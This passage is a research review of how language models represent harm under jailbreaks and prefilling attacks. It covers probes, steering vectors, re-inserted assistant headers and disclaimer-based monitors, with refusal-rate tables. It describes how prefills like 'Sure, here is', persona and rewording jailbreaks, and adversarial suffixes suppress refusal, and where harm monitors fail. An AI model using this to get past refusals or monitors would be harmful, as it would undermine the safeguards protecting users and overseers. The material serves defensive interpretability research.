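Kwon tested a prefilling attack, which Zhao and colleagues' exceptions and steering experiments did not involve. Using the probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, Kwon measured the harm signal in requests that models normally refuse but answer when the response is prefilled with "Sure, here is". The last two columns of the table show the probe's average scores.

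| Model | Refusal, no prefill | Refusal, prefill | Probe AUC | Score, harmful requests answered under prefill | Score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.990 | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.122 |

Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would miss a reply that avoids the question in other words. But in a sample of 50 attacked replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 contained no refusal phrase, and 45 of those were coherent harmful answers. Two larger models behaved similarly, although the attack was less effective on them. The refusal rate fell from 0.98 to 0.24 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.00 to 0.15 in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, and the probe's AUC was 1.00 in both.

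The probe reads a token that comes before the prefill, so its scores must be the same with and without the prefill. Kwon found that the scores were high for the requests the models went on to answer. This is evidence against the explanation that the models complied because their signal of harm was weak all along and only a fragile tendency to refuse had kept them safe.

Kwon also reports that the requests Qwen2.5-1.5B answered scored as high as the ones it refused, 0.975 against 0.966. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups largely overlap and their averages could hardly differ. The model still refused so few requests under the attack that Kwon took the "refused" group from the run without a prefill, and the model answered nearly all of those requests once the prefill was there.

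Kwon's probe reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses its first word. Zhao and colleagues found that states at this position group by whether the model refuses, so the probe might be detecting a planned refusal instead of harm. Results from SmolLM2 can test this, because it answers 37% of the harmful requests even without a prefill. If those requests had scored like harmless ones, the average score over all the harmful requests would have been at most about 0.65. It was 0.958, so the probe must have given high scores to many requests that the model would not have refused.

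### When the opening leaves the outcome open

With a strong prefill, the model answers nearly every request, so there is almost no variation for the harm signal to explain. Kwon therefore tried a weaker, noncommittal prefill, with which Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29.

The requests the model refused tended to have higher harm scores. The score predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.63 at layer 12 and 0.72 at the best layer. The length of the request and the number of alarming words in it barely predicted refusal, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54, and adjusting for them did not weaken the harm score's predictive power. Kwon concludes that a full-strength prefill overrides a harm signal that would otherwise influence refusal.

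The evidence for this is suggestive at best. With 41 refusals and 29 answers, a standard approximation gives an AUC of 0.63 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.76, which does not quite rule out chance. The 0.72 is inflated because it comes from picking the best layer after seeing the results. Kwon also notes that the requests differ in topic, severity and formality, any of which could affect both the score and the outcome. Harm strength explains only part of the outcome, since a probe trained directly to tell refusals from answers reached about 0.85.

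### Attacks that rewrite the request

Many jailbreaks change the request, for example by wrapping it in a role-play or adding a string of odd characters, which can weaken the harm signal the model forms when it reads the request.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) assembled 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. To find a harm direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one while keeping most of its words and sentence structure. They then took the average difference between the model's activations on the two versions at the last token of the instruction. Because the two versions are worded similarly, the direction is less likely to reflect differences in style.

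In Vicuna 13B, the hidden states move sharply towards the harm direction near the end of a plain harmful request. Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks reduced the states' similarity to this direction. The other models showed the same pattern, though the reduction was much smaller in MPT 7B. Some of the reduction may occur simply because a jailbreak can change the words just before the measurement.

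How much a jailbreak weakened the signal did not predict how often it succeeded. The two kinds that weakened it most were not the most successful, and one that succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B weakened it comparatively little.

A second experiment better shows how much the weakening matters. For each kind of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues averaged the change it made to the hidden states. Subtracting that average while the model ran stopped nearly all the attacks that had previously worked, including attacks of other kinds. They then removed the harm component from each average and subtracted what was left. In Vicuna 13B, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from about 2% to 48%. Subtracting a random vector left 66% successful, so the remainder still had some effect. In MPT 7B, removing the harm component made almost no difference. In most of the models, then, these attacks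 seem to work largely, but not entirely, by suppressing the harm signal.

Zhao and colleagues report that jailbreaks lower the refusal signal overall, but that the harm signal stays high for some of them. The two studies are compatible if an attack can weaken the harm signal without reversing it. Arditi and colleagues had earlier examined a single adversarial suffix, a string appended to a request to make the model comply, in one model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The attention heads that contribute most to that direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. Because the measurements were of the refusal direction, they don't show whether the harm signal also fell.

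A monitor that reads the harm signal over the request is therefore safe from prefills but not from jailbreaks in general. In Kwon's test, this kind of monitor caught every attacked AdvBench request with no false alarms on Alpaca. Zhao and colleagues built a similar monitor, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by which group its hidden state falls into. On harmful requests rewritten to be persuasive, it was right 75% of the time with Qwen2 as the host model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, was right 17.8% of the time. But on a mostly plain set of requests, Llorente-Saguer found that Latent Guard caught 57.6% of the harmful ones at a false alarm rate of 1%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%.

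### Harm or alarming words

All of this assumes that the probes detect harm and not some other difference, even a trivial one, between the two sets of requests. In the copies that Llorente-Saguer used, every AdvBench request ended in a punctuation mark and almost no Alpaca instruction did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation reached an AUC above 0.99, as high as Kwon's probes. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything else. If Kwon's copies had the same pattern, a probe could have matched Kwon's results without any information about harm.

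The probe could also take a more obvious shortcut by reacting to alarming words. Kwon tested for this with XSTest, a dataset that contains both harmless questions written to sound dangerous and unsafe questions. The harmless questions scored 0.21 on average, and only 12% scored above 0.5, so alarming words alone were usually not enough to trigger the probe. But the unsafe questions averaged only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench requests. The probe separated the two groups of XSTest questions with an AUC of 0.79.

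Kwon tried to fix this by adding a second source of harmful requests to the training data. The average score for unsafe questions rose to 0.89, but the average for harmless ones also rose, to 0.61, and 64% of the harmless ones now scored above 0.5. The AUC was practically unchanged at 0.78. The extra data raised scores for both kinds of question without making the probe any better at telling them apart.

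In another experiment, Kwon sorted existing requests by whether they were harmful and whether they sounded alarming, with 120 requests in each group. The harmful requests all came from AdvBench, and a fixed list of trigger words divided them in two. The alarming but harmless group came from XSTest and the plain harmless group from Alpaca. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, without a prefill, were:

| Requests | Refusal rate | Average harm score |
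|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | 1.00 | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without trigger words | 1.00 | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming | 0.59 | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain | 0.08 | 0.035 |

The model refused more than half of the alarming but harmless questions, although the probe gave them low scores. This is further evidence that the probe detects something other than an upcoming refusal. The model refused every harmful request, with or without trigger words, so the test could not show whether trigger words make refusal of harmful requests more likely. Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful requests with trigger words, 59% of those without, and 12% of the alarming but harmless questions. If the groups were again about 120 requests each, the gap between 66% and 59% could easily be due to chance.

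A list of trigger words can't include every clue in a request's wording. Requests about insider trading or destroying a boss's car counted as free of trigger words, even though "destroy" is a strong clue. The two AdvBench groups also share a blunt style that Alpaca lacks. The experiment shows that the probe doesn't depend on the listed words, but it could still depend on other features of how AdvBench requests are written.

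Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, show how much such features can contribute. They computed harm directions at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, using harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. Near the start of training, when the model's weights were still close to random and it could not have learned anything about harm, the directions already separated the two sets of prompts with an AUC of about 0.9 or higher. This was possible because the two datasets use different words, and even random weights preserve differences between words.

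When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning, the AUC early in training fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8, but it was high again in the finished chat models. They also tried pairs of datasets in which the harmless prompts were edited versions of the harmful ones, with the same structure. On these pairs, the AUC started near chance, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and mostly rose with training. Trained models therefore carry information about harm that goes beyond wording, but a high AUC between two unrelated datasets can't show how much.

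Llorente-Saguer found that directions fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca, with the punctuation removed, could distinguish harmful requests in two unseen datasets from XSTest's harmless questions, with average AUCs of 0.975 or higher. But the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, so differences in style could have helped. Kwon's 0.79 comes from a harder test, because both the harmful and harmless requests are from XSTest, and it is a better guide than 0.99 to how well that probe detects harm in unfamiliar requests. It may still understate what the hidden states contain, since Kwon trained the probe on AdvBench's phrasing and tested it on questions written differently.

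## What happens to the harm signal as the response is written

A prefill can't change the harm signal in the model's hidden states over the request, but each token of the response has its own hidden states. To look for harm there, some researchers read those states directly, while others add a short fixed text after the response and measure how the model handles it.

### Directions in the first 32 tokens

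Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for harm and refusal directions in the response as well as the request, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They averaged the hidden states over the first 32 response tokens. The models would normally refuse the harmful requests, so to obtain harmful replies the researchers erased the refusal direction while the models wrote. Let H be the average state over harmful replies to harmful requests, R the average over refusals of harmful requests, and B the average over harmless replies to harmless requests. The two directions are then:

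response harm direction = (H − B) / ‖H − B‖

response refusal direction = (R − H) / ‖R − H‖

Chua and colleagues applied these directions to three kinds of successful jailbreak, none of which used a prefill. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR rewords the request, and CodeAttack hides it in code. The table shows the pattern in a late layer of Llama.

| Attack | Harm, end of request | Refusal, end of request | Harm, response |
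|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Below harmless requests | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

PAIR, which rewords harmful requests, is the most informative case. At the last token of the instruction, the reworded requests scored even lower for harm than ordinary harmless ones, yet the replies scored as high as other harmful replies. If the response tokens had only carried forward the score from the instruction, the replies should have scored low too. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can detect harmful content while generating it, even if it didn't detect harm in the request.

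This is reasonable evidence that a sign of harm can arise during the reply, with some qualifications. The model could store information about the request at tokens other than the last instruction token, and Kwon cites work by Doda that found evidence of harm on earlier tokens of disguised requests. The result for Qwen is also less clear, because Chua and colleagues describe PAIR's requests as having moderate to high harm readings in one analysis of that model and negative readings in another. They also took each category's response reading at its peak token, because the attacks differ in when harm becomes visible. This favours high readings and hides how long they last.

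We can learn more about the response harm direction from its definition. At layer 27, its cosine similarity with the response refusal direction was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Both are positive, which means that

(H − B) · (R − H) > 0

and therefore that R lies further along the harm direction than H does. On average, refusals scored as more "harmful" than harmful answers. Since a refusal contains no harmful instructions, the direction can't be measuring only the harm in the reply. It may also respond to the harm in the request, which might register more strongly when the model refuses, or to refusal itself.

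The same inequality also means that H lies further along the refusal direction than B. Any reply whose states resemble those of the harmful reference replies will therefore score higher on "refusal" than a harmless reply, whether or not the model has any tendency to refuse at that point. This could explain why successful DAN and PAIR replies also scored high on the refusal direction, which Chua and colleagues interpret as a refusal signal that arrives too late to change the reply.

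The harm directions for requests and responses stayed fairly well aligned in late layers of Llama, but in Qwen their cosine similarity was only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. So a probe trained on requests could miss much of the harm signal in a Qwen model's response.

### The first token after a prefill

Kwon's main experiments used a smaller Qwen2.5 model and an actual prefilling attack. Kwon took the hidden state at the point where the model starts to write and projected it onto the direction of the harm probe trained on requests. The average projection for harmful requests was 2.80 with no prefill, when the model went on to refuse, and 0.22 after the prefill "Sure, here is".

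This drop is weak evidence that the harm signal has almost disappeared, because the projection depends on the token being measured. A harmless remark as the opening lowered the projection further, to −0.82, and an opening that agreed to write a poem gave −0.11. If the projection measured how much of the request's harm the model still registered, an unrelated remark would have to remove more of it than a promise to comply. Kwon therefore treats the drop as an illustration only.

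The starting value of 2.80 is also hard to interpret. Without a prefill, the model is about to refuse, and states near the end of the prompt tend to group by whether the model will refuse. Part of the drop could therefore occur because the model is no longer about to refuse, even if the harm signal hasn't changed. Given the Qwen cosines, the harm information could also still be present but lie along a different direction in the reply.

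A more useful comparison would place the same opening after harmful and harmless requests. The measured token would then be identical in both groups, so any difference would have to come from the request. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) also tried to probe the first few response tokens after a prefill, but it can't help here because Mitra announced in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported.

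### Inserting a second assistant header

Another approach is to add the same text after every response and read the model's states there. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used the assistant header, which normally appears once, just before the reply. They paused the model partway through a reply and inserted the header again, directly after the text written so far.

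They tried two ways of using it. In the first, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the new header. If those tokens contain a refusal, the reply ends there. Otherwise the program discards them and continues the original reply. In the second, the model writes nothing after the header. The researchers pass the hidden state at one of the inserted tokens to a linear probe, whose output determines whether the reply stops. Neither method recomputes the states of the earlier text.

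To get harmful answers long enough to test these methods on long prefills, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They used the first d tokens of an answer as a prefill of depth d.

Without a second header, the models rarely recovered. On AdvBench requests, a prefill of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in the open-weight models. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens and roughly 0% to 15% with longer prefills, up to 2,500 tokens.

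These figures are much lower than Qi and colleagues' results might lead one to expect, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat still avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time after 40 harmful tokens. But Qi and colleagues asked a judge model whether the response was harmful, while Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases. A reply that turned vague or changed the subject could count as safe in the first study but not as a refusal in the second.

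The second header changed the outcome dramatically. The table shows how often each method stopped Gemma-2-9B after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens.

| Source of requests | No second header | Header, model writes | Header, probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

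The probe's score stayed close to 100% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens in all the open-weight models, although its training examples came from only the first 500 tokens of each reply. Claude's hidden states aren't public, so Zhang and colleagues used the API to add an extra assistant turn and let Claude write from there. Claude's refusal rate returned to at least 90% at all depths.

The last column of the table gives the classifier's decisions; the model itself did not refuse in those cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, was less likely to start refusing again after a new header, but the classifier still detected harm nearly every time. Information about harm can therefore be easy to read at the new header even if it doesn't lead the model to refuse.

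### What the probe learned to detect

Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. They sampled each reply every 25 tokens, inserted the header at that point and recorded a hidden state. Across the model families, the best probes classified more than 99.5% of the validation examples correctly. Always answering "harmless" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

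The harmful training replies came from the same fine-tuned GPT model that wrote the prefills for the main test. The harmless replies came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and WildJailbreak, a dataset built around jailbreak prompts. A probe could therefore have scored well by recognising that model's writing style. The near-perfect results up to 2,500 tokens don't rule this out, since the same model wrote all of that text.

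The jailbreak tests are more convincing because the target models wrote their own replies. On 50 AdvBench requests, four kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Gemma-2-9B an average of 76.5% of the time. With the probe checking every 25 tokens, that rate fell to 2.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 95.0% to 5.0%. The Gemma probe also raised few false alarms, stopping 0.4% of replies to XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions and no more than 1.8% on any of seven ordinary benchmarks. The probe must have learned something more general than one model's style.

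Further training made the Gemma probe much worse at catching jailbreaks, but had little effect on its detection of prefills. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca instructions, it still caught more than 99% of prefills at 100 tokens. But after only 500 steps, it missed half of the attacks by AutoDAN, a method that searches for readable jailbreak prompts, compared with 2% originally. The signal in the prefills may be durable, or their familiar writing style may have made them easier to catch.

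### Whether "entangled" means absent

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect harm from the last ordinary token of the reply, without inserting a header. They report that harmful and harmless examples became more "entangled" at these tokens as the reply went on, but separated more clearly at the inserted header. This would be strong evidence that the harm signal fades if "entangled" meant that the information was gone.

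The evidence for entanglement comes from t-SNE maps, which reduce vectors with thousands of numbers to points on a plane while trying to keep similar vectors close together. Differences in topic or grammar can dominate such a map, so two groups may overlap on it even if a linear probe could separate them using the full vectors. The accuracy figures printed on the maps don't show whether a probe could do this, because they come from classifiers trained on the two-dimensional points.

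Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the full vectors. They plot the probes' accuracy without stating values, and it is lower for ordinary response tokens than for the header at every layer and in every model family. This supports the claim that the harm signal is harder to read from response tokens, but not the claim that it is absent. Chua and colleagues' results also suggest that response tokens carry usable information, though they averaged over 32 tokens, which smooths out differences between individual tokens.

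The harm signal should be harder to read from ordinary tokens than from an inserted header token. One sampled token might be a comma, the next a number and the next half of a chemical name, and each state must help predict a different next word. The header token is always the same, so more of the variation in its state comes from the text before it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a newline is also always the same, and Zhang and colleagues found that an inserted newline gave a much weaker signal than header tokens. During safety training, the header comes just before the model refuses or answers, so training has put more pressure on models to gather information about harm there.

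### How readily the model accepts a disclaimer

Jailbroken models sometimes end a harmful answer with a warning that it is illegal or unethical. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measurement based on this tendency, called SafeProbing. SafeProbing adds "Note that this is" to the reply and calculates how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical".

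Let z be the conversation so far, s the words "Note that this is", and d₁ to dₙ the tokens of "illegal and unethical". The disclaimer loss is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(dᵢ | z, s, d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

A low loss means that the model gives the disclaimer a high probability as a continuation. If the disclaimer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is about 0.48. The researchers usually flag a reply when the loss falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token.

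Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared checking once at the end of the reply with checking repeatedly while the model was writing. The table shows the percentage of attacks that ended safely for three jailbreaks that disguise or rewrite the request, none of which is a prefilling attack.

| Model and attack | No defence | One check at the end | Checks at 5% of steps | Checks at 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
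| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7 | 28.8 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReNeLLM | 20.4 | 33.1 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DRA | 5.6 | 61.5 | 93.3 | 95.6 |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.2 | 86.9 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ReNeLLM | 0.8 | 75.6 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B, DRA | 15.6 | 91.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Checking during generation was better in every case, but the difference was much larger for Qwen. With Mistral, a single check at the end already caught most of the attacks.

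Some of the improvement comes from checking more often. Checking 5% of the steps in a 500-token reply means about 25 checks, and the reply is flagged if the loss falls below the threshold at any of them. That would also produce more false alarms on harmless replies. But when Zhao, Wang and colleagues took the lowest loss during generation for both harmful and harmless replies, the two groups overlapped much less than they did with a check at the end. Extra checks alone wouldn't reduce the overlap this way.

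The disclaimer loss seems to reflect harm in the response more than harm in the request. In an example using the ReNeLLM attack, the check worked best immediately after the model wrote harmful content and became much weaker later. The harm in the request doesn't change, so a loss that mainly reflected it should have stayed fairly steady throughout the reply. However, the wording of the test could produce the same pattern, since "this" naturally refers to whatever the model has just written.

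The original models wrote the text, and the scores in the table come from copies that Zhao, Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned to expect the disclaimer after harmful replies. The models mostly had this ability before fine-tuning. At the same threshold, the method made an average of 90.3% of these attacks on Qwen end safely without fine-tuning and 93.1% with it. For Mistral, the figures were 87.4% and 97.8%. Without fine-tuning, the method wrongly stopped 23 replies to harmless XSTest questions for Qwen and 17 for Mistral.

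Mistral's safety training is weak. Without a defence, it gave safe replies to only 44.4% of plain AdvBench requests, yet it still predicted the disclaimer after harmful text. It could have learned this without any training to refuse, because warnings often follow descriptions of dangerous or illegal acts in ordinary writing.

The loss also depends heavily on wording. For successful AutoDAN attacks on the original Qwen, the average loss was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical", 2.28 for "against the law" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful", which correspond to typical probabilities of about 56%, 10% and 1% per token. All three phrases express similar judgments, so the loss partly measures how familiar a phrase is. Comparing the loss for the same phrase after different replies is informative, but we can learn little from a single value about how harmful the model takes the text to be.

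### Poor separation before the reply begins

On Zhang and colleagues' maps, harmful and harmless conversations are thoroughly mixed at depth 0, before the model has written anything. Kwon's probe separated harmful from harmless requests at almost the same point, with AUCs of 0.99 or higher. The tasks were very different, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

Kwon compared AdvBench requests with Alpaca instructions. Zhang and colleagues used real conversations and material from a jailbreak dataset, which supplied about half of their harmless examples. Harmful requests are harder to distinguish from harmless ones when both may look suspicious, as the lower AUC of Kwon's probe on XSTest also suggests. PAIR's reworded requests are a more extreme case, since they looked harmless in Llama at the end of the instruction.

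The labels also differed. Zhang and colleagues labelled each conversation by whether the reply was harmful, but at depth 0 there is no reply yet. The state can therefore contain information about the label only if the request already makes clear what kind of answer will follow. Their claim about depth 0 is based on two-dimensional maps, while Kwon's AUC comes from a probe on the full vector.

Kwon's result applies to prefilling attacks on plainly harmful requests, where the harm signal is strong from the start. The improvement deeper into the response in Zhang and colleagues' data shows that the response adds information when it is unclear whether the request is harmful, but not that the signal is missing when the model begins a typical prefilled answer.

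### Recovering a judgment or making a new one

Zhang and colleagues describe the header as a key that unlocks a safety judgment the model has already made. The model may instead be making a new judgment when the header is inserted, one that was not in its states while it was writing the previous sentence. The inserted tokens pass through every layer, as the original header did, and can draw on the whole conversation.

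The information must already be in the earlier states in some form, because the header has no other source. The response tokens may already encode that the text is harmful, so that the header only collects that fact. Or they may encode separate details, such as the topic and the fact that the text gives instructions, which the header first combines into a judgment of harm. A probe at the header would succeed in either case.

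Zhang and colleagues tracked several features associated with refusal in Gemma 2 during a harmful answer to a single prompt. The features were nearly inactive throughout the answer and became active at the inserted header. This suggests that the model makes a new decision about refusing at that point. It is weaker evidence about whether the model represents harm, since a model can do so without activating refusal features. The result also comes from only one example, and the tool for extracting the features was built for the base model, not the chat model they studied.

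The return of refusal doesn't prove that the model has assessed the reply. Safety training has taught it to refuse plainly harmful requests immediately after an assistant header, and a second header recreates that situation. The request is still in the conversation, with its harm signal intact, so the model could refuse again because of the request alone, without using the 500 tokens in between. This would fit shallow alignment well, since the tokens after the new header are again the first tokens of a reply.

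Jailbreaks that disguise the request are a better test, because the model had already failed to refuse after the first header. Letting it write after a second header reduced the average success rate of four such attacks from 72.0% to 7.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 76.5% to 19.5% in Gemma-2-9B. The request hadn't changed, so the harmful reply probably helped cause the refusals. Repeated checks also gave the model more chances to refuse, and a second header is unusual in the middle of a reply. Neither explains most of the effect, because the same procedure led to refusals on at most 0.6% of the questions in any of Gemma's ordinary benchmarks.

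SafeProbing raises the same question, since the phrase "Note that this is" prompts an assessment. These methods show that the model can produce a judgment about its reply when the added text calls for one, but not whether it had already formed that judgment while writing. To find that out, researchers would need to read the judgment from the response tokens themselves, or block the header's access to particular tokens and see whether the signal remains.

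### Separating the request from the reply

Nearly all of these studies compare harmful replies to harmful requests with harmless replies to harmless requests. The problem this creates is easy to see with a simple model. Let r be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if not, let c be the same for the continuation, and suppose a probe's score is

score = a × r + b × c

where a is the effect of the request and b the effect of the continuation. The usual comparison gives scores of 0 and a + b. If the difference is 2, the probe might respond only to the request (a = 2, b = 0), only to the reply (a = 0, b = 2), or equally to both. Mismatched pairs would give a and b separately.

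The table shows where the studies discussed here have taken measurements from the response or from text added after it.

| | Harmful continuation | Harmless continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Chua and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Kwon, at the first token after a harmless opening; Chua and colleagues, refusals over the first 32 tokens |
| Harmless request | None of these studies | The same three studies as in the cell above left, as a comparison group |

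The evidence on harmful requests with harmless continuations is limited. Kwon's measurement covers a single position and depends strongly on the token there. Chua and colleagues used refusals to define a refusal direction and did not set out to test whether the harm signal persists. A refusal is also an unusual kind of harmless text, because it responds directly to the harm in the request.

The empty cell, harmful replies to harmless requests, matters most for deciding whether a signal for the reply's harm exists separately from the request's. PAIR comes closest to filling it because its requests look harmless in Llama at the last instruction token, but they are still harmful requests, and some of their other tokens may reveal the harm. SafeProbing's fine-tuning data label each reply as harmful or harmless, which should push the trained scorer to judge the reply, but its tests still pair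 harmful replies with harmful requests.

If a researcher fills in the table by attaching a harmful answer to an unrelated question about gardening, the model may react to the mismatch rather than the harm. A control with an equally irrelevant but harmless answer would show how much of the reaction comes from the mismatch. A more natural test would start with a relevant answer to a harmless question and then drift into harmful material.

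To test whether the harm signal fades, the researcher could place the same continuation after a harmful request and after a harmless one, then train a probe to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations at the response tokens. Because the replies would be identical, this test avoids the problem with Kwon's projection. Training and testing a separate probe at 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens would show how much information about the request's harm remains at each point.

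## How the prefilled text overcomes refusal

To test whether a sign of harm affects what Qwen2.5-1.5B writes next, Kwon changed the model's hidden states, and later its attention, while it continued replies that began with "Sure, here is". With the prefill alone, the model refused at most 7% of AdvBench requests. Kwon looked for changes that would restore refusal and paired each with a control.

### Replacing the whole hidden state

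Replacing the model's whole hidden state brought refusal back more often than any other change. Kwon replaced the state at the point where the model starts to write with the average state from the end of either harmful or harmless requests. Both kinds of state brought refusal back equally often, for 97% to 100% of requests depending on the layer, so the change did not work by restoring information about harm. Phi-3-mini refused every time with either one.

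Kwon calls the effect generic disruption, but it may be slightly more specific. Both replacement states come from the last token of a prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply. Either one could make the model start its reply over, much as a second assistant header does. If so, the patch cancels the prefill, and the model refuses because of the request. A random vector of the same size would help test this, but Kwon's controls for this patch don't include one.

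### Adding the harm direction

A narrower change leaves the hidden state in place and adds only the harm direction from Kwon's request-side probe. When Kwon added this direction at layer 12 to every response token, including the prefilled ones, the model refused 48% of 100 harmful requests. With 24 random directions of the same length, all at right angles to the harm direction, it refused 14% on average, a difference of 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). The effect was only slightly smaller when Kwon computed the harm direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, at 42% against 13%.

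Individual random directions restored anywhere from 0% to 60% of refusals, so at least one of them did better than the harm direction. At layer 8, the harm direction restored 33% and the random ones 16% on average, but four of the random ones beat it. Kwon's confidence intervals show that the harm direction works better than a typical random direction, but not that it is exceptional.

Adding the harm direction to the response also had some effect on harmless requests, and the model refused 12% of them. When Kwon added it to the request tokens as well, the model refused 58% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. We would expect this if the direction carries information about harm, because adding it to a harmless request would make the request itself look harmful.

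### Where in the response it matters

Kwon next varied which tokens received the harm direction. The 22-token window covered the prefill and the first 18 tokens the model wrote, so its first half contained the prefill and about seven generated tokens.

| Tokens that received the harm direction | Strength at each token | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole window | Normal | 41% |
| Whole window | Half | 0% |
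| First half | Normal | 42% |
| Second half | Double | 6% |
| Every other token | Normal | 1% |
| Every other token | Double | 48% |

Adding the direction to only the first half of the window worked as well as adding it to the whole window. The total amount added can't explain this. With the same total, adding it to the first half at normal strength restored 42%, while adding it to the whole window at half strength restored 0% and adding it to every other token at normal strength restored 1%. The direction has to reach a certain strength at individual tokens early in the window. Adding it at only one token, where the model starts to write, restored 9%.

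"Late" here refers only to the second half, from about the eighth generated token to the eighteenth, when the model is probably still in its first or second sentence. A refusal that began there would have at most 11 tokens in which to appear. The result shows that the response is easiest to redirect near its start, but provides little evidence about the 500th token, where Zhang and colleagues brought refusals back by inserting a new header.

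In a follow-up with 60 requests, adding the direction in only the first third of the window restored refusal for 50% of them, compared with 57% for the first half and 50% for the whole window. When Kwon skipped the prefilled tokens and added the direction only to tokens the model had generated, refusal stayed between 0% and 3%. Adding the direction to the prefilled tokens was therefore necessary, but adding it to them and at most the first generated position restored refusal for only 10%.

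The prefilled tokens may matter so much because the model computes its first word from the hidden state at the last prefilled token, and attention gives every later token access to the states of all the prefilled tokens. Changing those states therefore affects both the model's first word and the information later tokens receive about how the response began.

### Adding the state of a model that is refusing

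Kwon obtained a stronger effect with a vector taken from the model's own refusals. For 260 harmful requests, Kwon averaged the layer-12 states over the early generated tokens, once without a prefill, when the model refused, and once with it, when the model complied:

d = (average state while refusing) − (average state while complying)

Adding d to the early part of prefilled responses to 100 other requests raised the refusal rate from about 0% to 74%, while adding a random vector of the same length restored no refusals. Adding d throughout the response raised the rate to 78%, and adding it at only the first position raised it to 13%. In Phi-3-mini, adding d to the early part resulted in a refusal rate of 69%, compared with 2% for the random control.

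A test on harmless requests suggests that adding d does more than push words such as "I can't" into the response. With the same prefill, d raised refusal of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%, while refusal of harmful ones rose to 75%. If d alone forced the words out, the two rates should have risen by similar amounts. The test was needed because the average state of a model writing a refusal must contain whatever makes it write such words. If d simply added them, we would learn little about harm from the experiment.

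The obvious explanation for the difference is the harm signal over the request, which the early response tokens can still access. Of all Kwon's interventions, this one gives the best evidence that the signal can still affect the output once something weakens the prefill's influence. It doesn't show that the signal causes the difference, though, because harmful and harmless requests also differ in style and in how easily the model answers them.

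### Why one vector works and the other fails

Adding the harm direction to the generated tokens alone had almost no effect. Kwon describes adding d to the generated part of the response, which restored three-quarters of refusals. Kwon argues that refusal depends on many dimensions of the hidden state, and that d captures all of them while the harm direction is a single line. But d is also a single vector, added in the same way, so the number of dimensions can't fully explain the difference.

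The harm direction separates harmful from harmless requests at the end of the prompt, while the vector d separates refusing from complying with the same requests at the response tokens. Measurements by Chua and colleagues suggest that a model in the middle of a harmful answer may already carry a sign of harm at those tokens. Strengthening that sign needn't change the next word, whereas adding d moves the model's internal state towards one from which it writes refusals.

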